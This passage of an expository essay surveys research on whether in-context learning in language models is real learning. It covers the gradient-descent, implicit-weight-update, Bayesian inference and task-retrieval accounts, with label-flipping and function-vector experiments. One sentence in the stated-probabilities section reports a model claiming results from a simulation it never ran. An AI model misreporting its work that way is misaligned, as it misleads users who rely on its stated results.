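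Shen and colleagues then tested LLaMA-7B itself. Gradient descent that averages over all the examples gives the same result whatever their order, but in-context learning depends on order. When the researchers put eight demonstrations of a news-sorting task in ten different orders, the model's output probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used versions of gradient descent that can depend on order. Fine-tuning also needed far more examples. The fine-tuned model sorted 42% of the news items correctly with eight examples and 69% with 512, and in-context learning reached roughly the latter figure with a handful.

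The result about order counts against exact gradient descent, but less clearly against something close to it. In a language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, whereas in von Oswald and colleagues' construction every example attends to all the others. Suppose we restrict the construction in the same way and change the second example in the worked case to (2, 3), so that no rule of this form fits both examples exactly. Two layers then predict 3.78 for the input 3 with the examples in one order and 3.84 in the other. A gradient-like process can therefore depend on order, though this doesn't show that it would depend on order as much as LLaMA does.

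Sensitivity to order is not evidence against learning, because animal learning also depends on order. A rat that hears a tone paired with shocks, and then hears it many times without them, ends up much less fearful of the tone than a rat that gets the same trials in reverse order.

### Context as a change of weights

In the worked example, the weight that changes belongs to a small regression model that exists only in the description of what the layer computes. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, ask what change to the network's own weights would have the same effect as the context. In each transformer block, attention passes a vector to a feedforward network, the small network that processes each position separately. Call this vector *a* when the demonstrations are absent and *a*_C when they are present, and let *W* be the feedforward network's first weight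 matrix. The block can then do without the demonstrations if *W* changes by

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2},\qquad\text{because}\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa+W(a_C-a)=Wa_C$$

The change has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It alters the matrix's output for *a* but not for any vector at right angles to *a*. To take an example with single numbers in place of vectors, if the weight is 2 and the context raises the input from 3 to 4, the output is 8. An input of 3 and a weight of 8/3 would also give 8.

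Dherin and colleagues prove this for any prompt, any weights, and any kind of layer that can take in context, including the recurrent layers that came before transformers. The only condition is that *a* isn't zero. Real blocks also add their input back to their output, which requires a second correction, to a vector of constants called the bias. The proof extends to a whole stack of blocks. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the outputs with the context matched those with the altered weights to about six decimal places.

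The original proof didn't quite fit the architecture of current models. In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour published *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, which covers every position in the text, every block, and the usual placement of layer normalization, which rescales the activations. They tested it only on small regression models. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the designs of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and other models, and tested it on real language models. In one test, they asked a Gemma 3 model with a billion weights for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. When they altered the weights and removed the prompt, the model produced the same forecast word for word, as long as the arithmetic was precise enough.

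### Does an equivalent update amount to learning?

The Mars prompt contains no demonstrations, and it would be odd to say that the model learned anything from it, but the equivalent weight change still exists. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that it exists for a network with random weights too. So the existence of such a change can't be what makes something a case of learning.

Dherin and colleagues also write the token-by-token changes as steps of gradient descent, which sounds more like learning, but they point out that any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way if the loss can differ at each step. The identity starts from the model's actual output, so it fits any behavior, including LLaMA's sensitivity to order, and no behavioral experiment can be evidence for or against it.

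The hardware also never stores the weight change or even computes it, which is why Dherin and colleagues call it implicit. A given set of demonstrations doesn't correspond to a single change, either. Each new query requires a new one, and Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute theirs for every word of the forecast. They note that infinitely many changes would have worked equally well, and that the equivalence doesn't imply that the transformer "explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm". Each weight change describes only one prediction, unlike the rat's single memory of the tone, which the rat uses many times.

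Dherin and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence. They fine-tuned a small regression transformer on the examples in its prompt and compared the resulting weight changes with the implicit ones. The two sets of changes reduced the error on new queries at a similar rate and pointed in similar directions. In a one-layer model, a single fixed change fitted to up to a hundred queries also nearly reproduced the context's effect on other queries. The demonstrations therefore seem to have a consistent effect across queries in these networks, as a learned rule should, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

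Defenders also have a good reply to the objection about storage, at least for linear attention. Because the multiplications can be grouped either way, a program can run a linear attention layer by keeping a running total. In the worked example, the scaled total is 0.2 after the first example and 1 after the second. This total is the learned weight, and the program can use it to answer any later query without the examples. A standard implementation keeps the keys and values separate and combines them only when a query arrives, but it makes the same predictions. It would be strange if the first program learned and the second did not. The lack of an explicitly updated weight is therefore a poor reason to deny that a network has learned.

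*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) takes a looser view, on which an in-context learner, like any standard learning algorithm, receives a set of training examples and returns predictions for new ones. Like the functional definition, this standard is easy to meet, since ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a straight line, meets it.

### What this says about the capacity to learn

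The networks in the regression experiments acquired their fitting procedure through training, whereas the spreadsheet's was programmed in. Training produced it because a network that could fit a new rule from a few examples made better predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as learning on two time scales, much like the outer and inner loops that Brown and colleagues described for GPT-3. The rules had random coefficients, so the same rule almost never appeared twice, and the network could not have already stored the one used in a given prompt. Unlike the Brussels shopkeeper, who already knew French, the network had to find the rule from the examples, although it already had a way of finding rules of that type.

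The network can learn only certain types of rule. A single linear attention layer, for example, can learn only linear ones. Von Oswald and colleagues got networks to fit sine waves by putting feedforward layers before the attention, so that the networks learned a linear rule over features shaped by training. Such networks still can't learn a rule that those features can't express. Something similar may explain why Gao and Gao's language models failed on third-letter rules. Human learners have limits of this kind too, so the restriction doesn't disqualify the model as a learner, but its capacity to learn could be very narrow.

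The gradient-descent view might extend beyond labeled examples. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) show in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* that when a prompt contains a model's earlier attempts and their scores, attention can combine the attempts much as a standard reinforcement-learning method would, giving more influence to those with higher scores. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying assumptions. Scored attempts are closer to the rewarded practice in Kimble's definition than anything in the foo/bar prompt.

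For large language models, the account remains a hypothesis about what pretraining on text produces. A process driven by error should respond more strongly to surprising examples than to expected ones, so some researchers look for the inverse frequency effect, a stronger response to rarer material. Matching predictions alone can't show that the account is right, because different accounts can predict the same thing. For example, Akyürek and colleagues' larger networks came close to ridge regression, which is a learning algorithm. But ridge regression also gives exactly the same predictions as someone who starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the coefficients and updates it correctly from the examples.

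## The view that the model infers which task it faces, and whether inference is learning

The Bayesian account of in-context learning offers an explanation for this match. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible hypotheses before any evidence. Evidence raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it best and lowers that of the others, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior. According to this account, pretraining gives a model a prior over tasks, demonstrations update it to a posterior, and the model completes the text in line with the most probable tasks. The account leaves the calculations inside the network largely unspecified, so it could be true of the same model as the gradient-descent view.

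### How demonstrations identify a task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the observation that a document usually keeps to one subject and format, so its next word is easier to predict once you know what kind of document it is. In a Wikipedia biography, for example, a nationality tends to follow the name and an occupation tends to follow the nationality. Xie and colleagues call this underlying pattern the document's latent concept, "latent" because the text never states it. A network that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the words so far. If a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the same kind of inference leads the model to complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

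The model's prediction is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{task}}p(\text{answer}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are only two possible tasks, giving a person's nationality or giving their occupation. Pretraining has given the occupation task a prior of 0.8 and the nationality task a prior of 0.2. Under the nationality task, the right nationality follows a name with probability 0.6. Under the occupation task it does so with probability 0.2, because some texts say "German physicist". A demonstration that gives the right nationality is therefore three times as probable under the nationality task, so it triples the odds of that task. The odds start at 1:4 and rise to 3:4 after one demonstration, 9:4 after two, and 27:4 after a third, "Pablo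 Picasso was Spanish".

| Demonstrations read | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of the occupation task | Probability of "Polish" for Marie Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The probability of "Polish" can't go above 0.6, however many demonstrations follow. The demonstrations indicate which task the model faces, but they contain no information about Marie Curie, whose nationality is already stored in the model from pretraining. Similarly, the Brussels shopkeeper found out which of her two languages to speak.

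A task with a prior of zero also stays at zero, because zero times any number is zero. Xie and colleagues therefore assume in their proof that the task in the prompt is one of the concepts behind the training documents. If the account is true of the foo/bar prompt, pretraining must already have given some probability to the rule that "foo" goes with pleasant sentences. It could have done so indirectly, through a broad family of tasks in which arbitrary words stand for familiar distinctions.

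Prompts join demonstrations in ways that ordinary text rarely does. In a real biography, for example, "Mahatma Gandhi" almost never comes straight after "German". Xie and colleagues prove that a model still infers the task, given enough demonstrations, as long as each one provides more information about the task than the unnatural joins obscure. The proof covers artificial documents from a simple kind of random generator and assumes the network has learned their statistics perfectly. When the researchers trained small networks on such documents, both transformers and an older type of network learned in context, and this ability depended on the documents having hidden concepts. Larger networks did better in context even when they predicted the training documents no better than smaller ones, which the theory doesn't explain.

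### Tasks that were not in the training data

If a model's prior came only from its training data, the model could never handle a task outside that data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by limiting the number of rules a network saw in training.

The single-weight example from the gradient-descent view shows how predictions depend on the prior. The demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit the rule "double it". Suppose training contained only two rules, "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 4". A Bayesian whose prior covers just those two will settle on "multiply by 1", the closer fit, and predict 3 for the input 3. More examples of doubling will make this Bayesian more certain of the wrong rule. A Bayesian with a bell-shaped prior over all multipliers predicts about 5.7 (at the noise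 level Raventós and colleagues used) and gets closer to 6 with each further example.

Their rules had eight coefficients instead of one, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. With up to about 64 rules in training, the network behaved like the first Bayesian, doing very well on the rules it had seen and badly on new ones. With more rules, it moved toward the second. Below a task-diversity threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (roughly 16,000 and 33,000), longer training on the same rules brought the network closer to the Bayesian who knows only those rules. Above the threshold, longer training brought the network closer to the Bayesian who considers every rule, although this made its predictions on the training rules slightly worse.

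Above the threshold, the network's behavior fits a broader prior than one taken from the training data, which is why Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian. It is unclear why a network would adopt a prior that makes it worse at what it was trained to do. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They model the network as a mixture of two predictors, a memorizing one whose prior covers the training tasks and a generalizing one whose prior covers the whole family they came from. Pretraining gradually shifts the balance toward the predictor that fits the data better, but also toward the simpler one, and a general method is simpler to represent than 30,000 separate rules. The account is hierarchical because it applies Bayesian updating both to the choice between predictors during pretraining and to the task during a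 prompt.

This model predicted the outputs of small transformers almost perfectly in three settings (drawing balls from urns, regression and classification), using three adjustable numbers and no access to the weights. It also explains transient generalization, in which a network trained at intermediate task diversity first learns to handle new tasks, then loses the ability with further training and falls back on memorized ones. The generalizing solution dominates early because it is simpler, but the memorizing solution fits the training data slightly better, and that advantage adds up over a long training run. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that doubling the number of training tasks should more than double the time before the ability disappears, and found that it does.

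Part of the prior in this version comes from the network's bias toward simple solutions, which the researchers have to estimate from its behavior. That makes the Bayesian account more flexible and so harder to refute. It also brings the account closer to learning. A network above the threshold ends up with coefficients that did not appear in training. Even if it only selects them from a range it had already allowed for, it can still be finding out something new, just as a carpenter finds out a table's length by picking it from the lengths marked on a tape.

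### Do language models update like Bayesians?

The tests described so far used small networks trained for the purpose. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models with a check that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. It is based on the principle that imagining more data should not change anyone's prediction on average, because imagined data contain no new evidence.

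Take a coin of unknown bias, and suppose that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start. After *h* heads in *n* flips, a Bayesian gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

With eight heads in ten flips, this comes to 9/12, or 0.75. Suppose the Bayesian imagines the eleventh flip before predicting the twelfth. The imagined flip is heads with probability 0.75, which raises the prediction to 10/13, and tails with probability 0.25, which lowers it to 9/13. The average of the two predictions, weighted by their probabilities, is still exactly 0.75. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Every Bayesian has to pass this martingale test when the order of the data doesn't matter, whatever the prior.

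Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions shift systematically as it fills in results, they are changing without any new data, and the company can't trust its estimate of how well the drug works.

Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian in models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, along with Llama 2 and Mistral. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they continued the sequence for 25 flips, though GPT-4 often failed. The models failed more often when they continued it for 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Some models' uncertainty also shrank too slowly as they were given more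 data. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The researchers acknowledge that long runs are a harsh test. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of drifting into some other kind of text, it has a 22% chance of drifting at least once over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. This could explain some of the failures on coin flips, but it explains less well the clear failures on shorter runs of other data.

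In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same failure in a more ordinary use of a language model. They had Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, answer one multiple-choice question many times in a row, adding each answer to the context for the next. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the researchers put a few independently generated answers in the prompt, or fine-tuned models to be consistent. They point out that settling doesn't prove that a model passes the full martingale test. Passing wouldn't prove much about learning from the world, either. A program that picked its first answer at random and repeated it forever would pass, because it behaves like a Bayesian who is certain from the start that all the answers will be the same.

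Defenders of the account reply that it was always meant to be approximate. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact Bayesian inference is incompatible with the order effects that Shen and colleagues and others found. They propose measuring how much worse a model predicts than a Bayesian would, in bits. One bit is the information in a fair coin flip. After 256 flips of a biased coin, two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction worse than a Bayesian, once the researchers had mixed a small amount of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities. The smaller model did much less well on a regression task with two input variables, where it was 0.32 bits worse after 100 examples.

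The coin result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because after 256 flips almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer. If 192 are heads, the observed frequency is 0.750 and the formula above gives 0.748. Short sequences are more informative. After a single head, the observed frequency of tails is zero, but a Bayesian still gives tails some probability. Chlon and colleagues found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian's than to the observed frequency, and that the difference was largest with few examples.

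Even so, *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that good average predictions aren't enough to show that a system is Bayesian. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) takes the sensible middle position that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only roughly approximates it, and that the differences between the two can be informative. Failures to match a Bayesian model matter less to the question of learning than the dispute suggests, since people are often bad at updating probabilities too and nobody concludes that they can't learn.

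### Stated probabilities

A model can also output explicit probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models play Twenty Questions about animals and identify fictional proteins from laboratory results. In the protein task, the prompt gave the prior and everything needed to calculate the probability of each result, so only one posterior was correct. Without a reasoning mode, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before answering, all five models they tested violated Bayes' rule badly. An ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments eventually assigned the right answer a probability over 30 percentage points higher than the models did.

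Reasoning closed most of this gap. In the simpler protein worlds, three recent models came close to the exact posterior, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. In harder worlds, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose to simulate but reported results from a simulation it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the ideal Bayesian.

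These experiments mostly test something different from what Xie and colleagues proposed. The Brussels shopkeeper may be very good at guessing a customer's language without being able to state the odds, and a model could likewise infer its task from demonstrations without being able to report a posterior. The success with reasoning doesn't support the account much either, since a model that writes out Bayes' rule and applies it is using a formula it knows from pretraining. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that language models' internal updating is not in general Bayesian, and suggest tracking probabilities in the software around the model instead.

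### One update under two names

Even if this account is roughly right, one can object that it describes inference and not learning. A doctor who diagnoses measles infers something about one patient, using medical knowledge that stays the same. On this view, learning would have to change the knowledge itself. The model in the names example likewise uses knowledge from pretraining to infer its task, without changing that knowledge.

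The coin shows why this distinction is hard to apply. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the bias *θ* after eight heads and two tails is

$$p(\theta\mid 8\text{ heads},2\text{ tails})\;\propto\;\theta^{8}(1-\theta)^{2}$$

and its mean is 0.75. A statistician would call the step from 0.5 to 0.75 inference about an unknown quantity. A gambler would say that ten flips were enough to learn that the coin favors heads. They are describing the same calculation.

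The calculation has the form of a simple memory. The uniform prior is equivalent to having seen one head and one tail. Each flip then adds one to the matching count, so the counts go from (1, 1) to (9, 3). *pymdp* (2022), a paper about a software library for modeling how agents perceive and act, calls such imaginary observations pseudocounts. It defines learning as approximate inference about a model's parameters.

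A transformer can behave as if it kept these counts while its weights stay fixed. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained one on sequences of zeros and ones, each with its own randomly chosen bias. A single prediction doesn't show how certain the network is, because 0.75 could be a firm estimate or the middle of a wide range. To measure its certainty, they had the network continue a sequence many times and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. With an empty prompt, the shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1, like the uniform prior. With a prompt of five ones and 27 zeros, they closely followed the correct posterior, which has counts of 6 and 28.

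### States and parameters

Some neuroscientists distinguish inference from learning. Karl Friston and others work on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. In *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, Friston and Frith (2015) distinguish a model's states, which change from moment to moment, from its parameters, which stay constant and encode regularities. They call updating beliefs about states inference and updating the parameters learning. In their simulations, a bird listening to a song infers what point the song has reached, and more slowly adjusts a parameter that controls how the song unfolds. Two birds that start with different parameters come to share a model by listening to each other.

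They suggest that in the brain, the parameters are the strengths of the connections between neurons. Parameters change more slowly because they accumulate errors over time. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes a third, still slower process, structure learning, which changes the form of the model. In *Supervised structure learning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2023), this can mean deciding whether a new observation calls for a category that the model doesn't yet have. All three processes are Bayesian updating in their scheme, so learning is a kind of inference.

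If a transformer's weights correspond to connections between neurons and its activations to neural activity, then pretraining is learning and in-context learning is only inference. But that conclusion depends on what distinguishes states, such as activations, from parameters, such as weights. The obvious candidates are how quickly they change, how long they last, and what kind of variable they are.

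Speed does not reliably distinguish inference from learning. Ten coin flips take a minute under either description. Connections in the brain can also change quickly. *The emergence of synchrony in networks of mutually inferring neurons*, which uses the same theory as Friston, models short-term changes in connection strength and describes each neuron as learning which of its inputs are most precise. Inference can also be slow, as when a sailor works out over several weeks that the monsoon has arrived.

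Persistence doesn't distinguish inference from learning either, since the results of both can last or fade, depending on memory. Someone who infers from an old letter that their grandparents met in Trieste may remember it for life, while an understudy may learn a part and forget it within days.

The kind of variable is more promising, but it depends on what one is modeling. Suppose a casino draws a new coin from a bag at the start of every evening. In a model of a single evening, the coin's bias is constant, so it is a parameter, and estimating it is learning. In a model of the whole season, the bias changes every night, so it is a state, and learning means finding out what mix of coins is in the bag. The ten flips and the estimate of 0.75 are the same in both cases. A language model's documents are like the casino's evenings. The model learns the mix of tasks in pretraining, and infers from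 the demonstrations which task it currently faces. That task is a state across documents but a parameter within a single prompt, where it stays fixed while the sentences change.

A coin's bias still differs from the side it is showing under a cup, because the bias applies to every future flip and the hidden side is the result of only one. The rule in the foo/bar prompt is like the bias, since it applies to any number of new sentences. What "it" refers to in Lampinen and colleagues' sentence about the trophy and the suitcase is more like the hidden side. This is a reason to see more learning in using demonstrations than in working out what a pronoun refers to, even if both are inference and the results of both disappear with the context.

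Theories of human learning can include this kind of inference. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* describes a Bayesian theory that treats motor learning as the inference of hidden contexts. On every trial, a person updates both the probability of each context and the motor memory that goes with it. In an example from *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, someone who has learned different ways of lifting heavy and light objects can use the size and texture of an object of unknown weight to judge which way to lift it. In this theory, a person can also infer that a context is new and form a separate memory for it. It therefore treats choosing an old memory, adjusting it and forming a new one as parts of a single learning process, although people acquire much less when they only choose.

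### What updating takes for granted

The learner has to be able to represent both hypotheses before the odds can move from 1:4 to 3:4. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) develops this point using David Hume's account of how people come to think in terms of cause and effect. Updating explains how a learner becomes more confident that one thing causes another, but not how she came to understand causation. According to Hume, the idea of a necessary connection comes from a feeling. After many cases in which one kind of event follows another, people feel compelled to expect the second when they see the first.

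Wu borrows a simpler example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and revises the probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. Bayesian theory can describe the revision, but it doesn't say how the person acquired the ideas of green, blue and violet. (Jerry Fodor's argument that nobody can learn new concepts by testing hypotheses starts from a similar observation.)

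Wu accepts that updating can be learning, and counts it as learning when a Bayesian model picks up general expectations, such as how much the members of a category tend to vary. But anyone who claims that a model has learned in this way has to say what it started with and what experience changed. Wu also holds that correct predictions alone don't show how a learner acquired its concepts or whether it believes what it predicts.

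Whether in-context learning meets this requirement depends on the task. In the names example, the model started with both tasks and with Marie Curie's nationality, and the demonstrations changed only the odds of each task. Above the task-diversity threshold, a regression network started with the general form of the rules and got the coefficients from the prompt. In the foo/bar prompt, only the pairing with the labels was new. For everyday prompts to large language models, it is much harder to know what the model started with. One way to find out is to give it demonstrations with the wrong labels and see whether it follows them.

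## The view that the prompt retrieves skills acquired in pretraining

If a model answers correctly after reading wrongly labeled demonstrations, it can't have learned the rule from the labels, so it must have had the rule already. Such results are the main support for a deflationary view of in-context learning, which holds that the model acquires the ability during pretraining and the demonstrations only select it.

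The Bayesian account fits this view. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a result much like Xie and colleagues', with a limit on how many examples the model needs. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". But both proofs cover only tasks in the pretraining data, so experiments are needed to find out whether language models are limited to those tasks.

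### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from one with 774 million weights up to GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They used two methods of getting an answer from each model. They put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that "negative" might follow a glowing film review. The models scored only 0 to 5 percentage points lower with random labels than with correct ones.

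Other changes hurt performance more. In most setups, replacing the demonstrations' sentences with sentences from an unrelated source reduced it by 3 to 16 points. When the models predicted the label directly, using random English words as labels reduced it by 5 to 16 points. Demonstrations with only sentences or only labels helped little or not at all. The models apparently relied on the demonstrations for the type of input text, the possible answers and the format.

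Min and colleagues say that whether in-context learning counts as learning depends on the definition. Models don't learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels in the examples, but they do if it includes adapting to the inputs, labels and format, and predicting better as a result. The functional definition from psychology supports the second answer, since a recurring set of labels is also a regularity in the environment.

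Random labels are also a weaker test than they seem. In a task with two classes, about eight of the 16 labels will be right and eight wrong, so the evidence for the normal labeling and for the reverse roughly cancels out. A good learner would then fall back on its prior, and a person given reviews labeled this way probably would too. Labels that are always wrong are more informative because they consistently support the reverse rule. Min and colleagues tried such labels on two models. The one with extra training on prompts with demonstrations kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification tasks, while the other, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points.

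### Flipped and arbitrary labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels of the demonstrations (16 per class) in six two-way classification tasks. They scored answers by the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models barely changed, and even the largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions (trained further on tasks phrased as instructions) never fell clearly below chance.

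Wei and colleagues also used "foo" and "bar" as labels, which hurt small models badly but large ones very little. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion. Instruction tuning helped with these labels, although it had made the models worse at following reversed ones. It seems to have improved their use of new labels while strengthening the usual meanings of familiar ones.

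The terms task recognition and task learning come from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. A model that only recognizes the task is sensitive to which inputs and labels appear in the demonstrations, but not to how they are paired:

$$p\big(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)=p\big(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\big)$$

Task learning, by contrast, depends on the pairs. Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels, and learning with arbitrary labels such as 0 and 1, which they assigned to the classes at random for each prompt. On 16 datasets, even models with 350 million weights scored above chance with random labels, but larger models and more demonstrations hardly improved accuracy. With arbitrary labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and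 OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the normal ones. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) later found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger.

The name "task learning" implies more than this test can show. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may connect the new labels to concepts from pretraining, which one could call an advanced form of recognition. The circuit that Gao and Gao found does roughly this, since it attaches new labels to a distinction the model could already draw. A model could similarly follow reversed labels by working out the usual answer and giving the opposite.

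Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested models on a distinction that could not have appeared in their pretraining data. The task was to identify who had written each of the private messages between two of the researchers. All but one of the models did better than chance, and larger LLaMA-2 models did better than smaller ones. The models may have learned in pretraining how writing styles differ in general, but they could learn how these two people wrote only from the prompt. This is the best evidence from the label experiments that demonstrations can do more than select a stored skill.

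Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label experiment, but measured the probabilities the models assigned to the correct answers. Random labels lowered these probabilities on all nine tasks for LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed the effect because their experiments used only 16 demonstrations, mostly small models, and some tasks on which the models were close to guessing. Accuracy can also stay the same while a model becomes much less certain.

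In the same measurements, models could follow reversed labels, but they remained less certain than with normal ones, and filling the context with more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Kossen and colleagues therefore reject Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override what they learned in pretraining. The disagreement is partly about whether "override" means changing the answer or removing every trace of the old preference. Kossen and colleagues also found that when the labeling changed halfway through a prompt, later demonstrations influenced the models more than earlier ones.

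Kossen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not conventional learning, because a conventional learner would eventually follow any consistent rule and would treat all its data equally. They describe this learner as an ideal that existing training methods may not always meet. People don't meet it either. A British driver who has learned to drive on the right after a week in France may still reach for the wrong side of the car.

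### Function vectors

Researchers can also test the retrieval view using a model's activations. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a method that Hendel and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a prompt gives eight countries with their capitals, then another country and a colon. The researchers record the vector at the final colon in one of the middle layers. They then give the model a new prompt containing only "Peru" and a colon, and replace the vector at that colon, in the same layer, with the recorded one. The model now tends to answer "Lima", although the new prompt contains no demonstrations. The recorded vector is called a function vector or task vector.

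Other researchers build the vector from the attention heads that contribute most to the effect. They add up these heads' outputs at the last position of the prompt *p* and add the sum, multiplied by a scaling factor *α*, to the vector *h* at the last position of the new prompt:

$$h\;\leftarrow\;h+\alpha\sum_{a}a(p)$$

This looks like retrieval because Peru need not appear in the prompt that produced the vector, so the fact that Lima is its capital must come from the weights. The vector only makes the model use its knowledge of capitals, much as the humming makes the pianist play a certain song.

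But a compact vector could also represent something the model has just computed, like the running total in a linear attention layer, and transplanting that total would transplant a learned rule. So function vectors are good evidence of retrieval for tasks like recalling capitals, where the vector doesn't contain the answer, and weaker evidence for other tasks.

Li and colleagues also found tasks that a single vector doesn't capture. In Gemma 3 models, vectors taken after more demonstrations worked better on 12 of 14 simple tasks. The other two involved counting the colors or fruits in a list of three words. The models got much better at these with more demonstrations, but vectors taken after 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Usable vectors also formed only at certain tokens, mainly just before an answer, although a simple classifier could identify the task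 from activations throughout the prompt. Activations can therefore contain information about which task the model faces without providing a vector that makes it perform the task.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, tried to find separate attention heads for recognition and learning. Each token in a model's vocabulary has a direction in activation space, and the model gives higher probability to tokens whose directions better match its final activation vector. In a film-review task, recognition heads move the vector toward the space spanned by the directions for "positive" and "negative", and learning heads turn it toward the correct one. Induction heads mostly belong with the recognition heads. The top tenth of induction heads ranked on average in about the top fifth for recognition but only around the middle for learning.

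This division doesn't correspond exactly to the one between retrieval and learning. Yang and colleagues identify a learning head by how much it favors the correct label over the others, but that score doesn't indicate where the head got the mapping. A head that favors "positive" after a glowing review could be using the demonstrations or what the model learned about the word in pretraining.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the demonstrations combine. They let the last position attend to one demonstration at a time, which gave them a separate function vector for each. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Inserting the sum also restored most of the full vector's effect on the answers.

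The heads attended more to informative demonstrations, meaning those that were less ambiguous about the task. For example, "paris → Paris" fits only "capitalize the word", whereas "Paris → Paris" also fits "copy the word". This preference grew when the demonstrations could draw on earlier ones. A fixed lookup triggered by the general appearance of the prompt wouldn't do this. But the result doesn't decide between the accounts in the earlier sections, because we would expect contributions to roughly add up under either one. In Bayesian updating, each demonstration adds to the log odds, and in a gradient step, each adds its own term to the change in the weights.

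### Tasks outside the pretraining data

If demonstrations only select among tasks from pretraining, a model should be unable to perform a task with a prior of zero. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, accept that a model can't select such a task directly, but show how it might still carry the task out. Suppose no training document ever extracted dates from invoices, converted them to another calendar and sorted the invoices by the result. A model that can do each step could do the whole task if it had a plan. The final error is at most the accumulated error of the steps, so one unfamiliar or unstable step can ruin the result. Their analysis takes the plan as given, though finding it may be the part that most deserves to be called learning.

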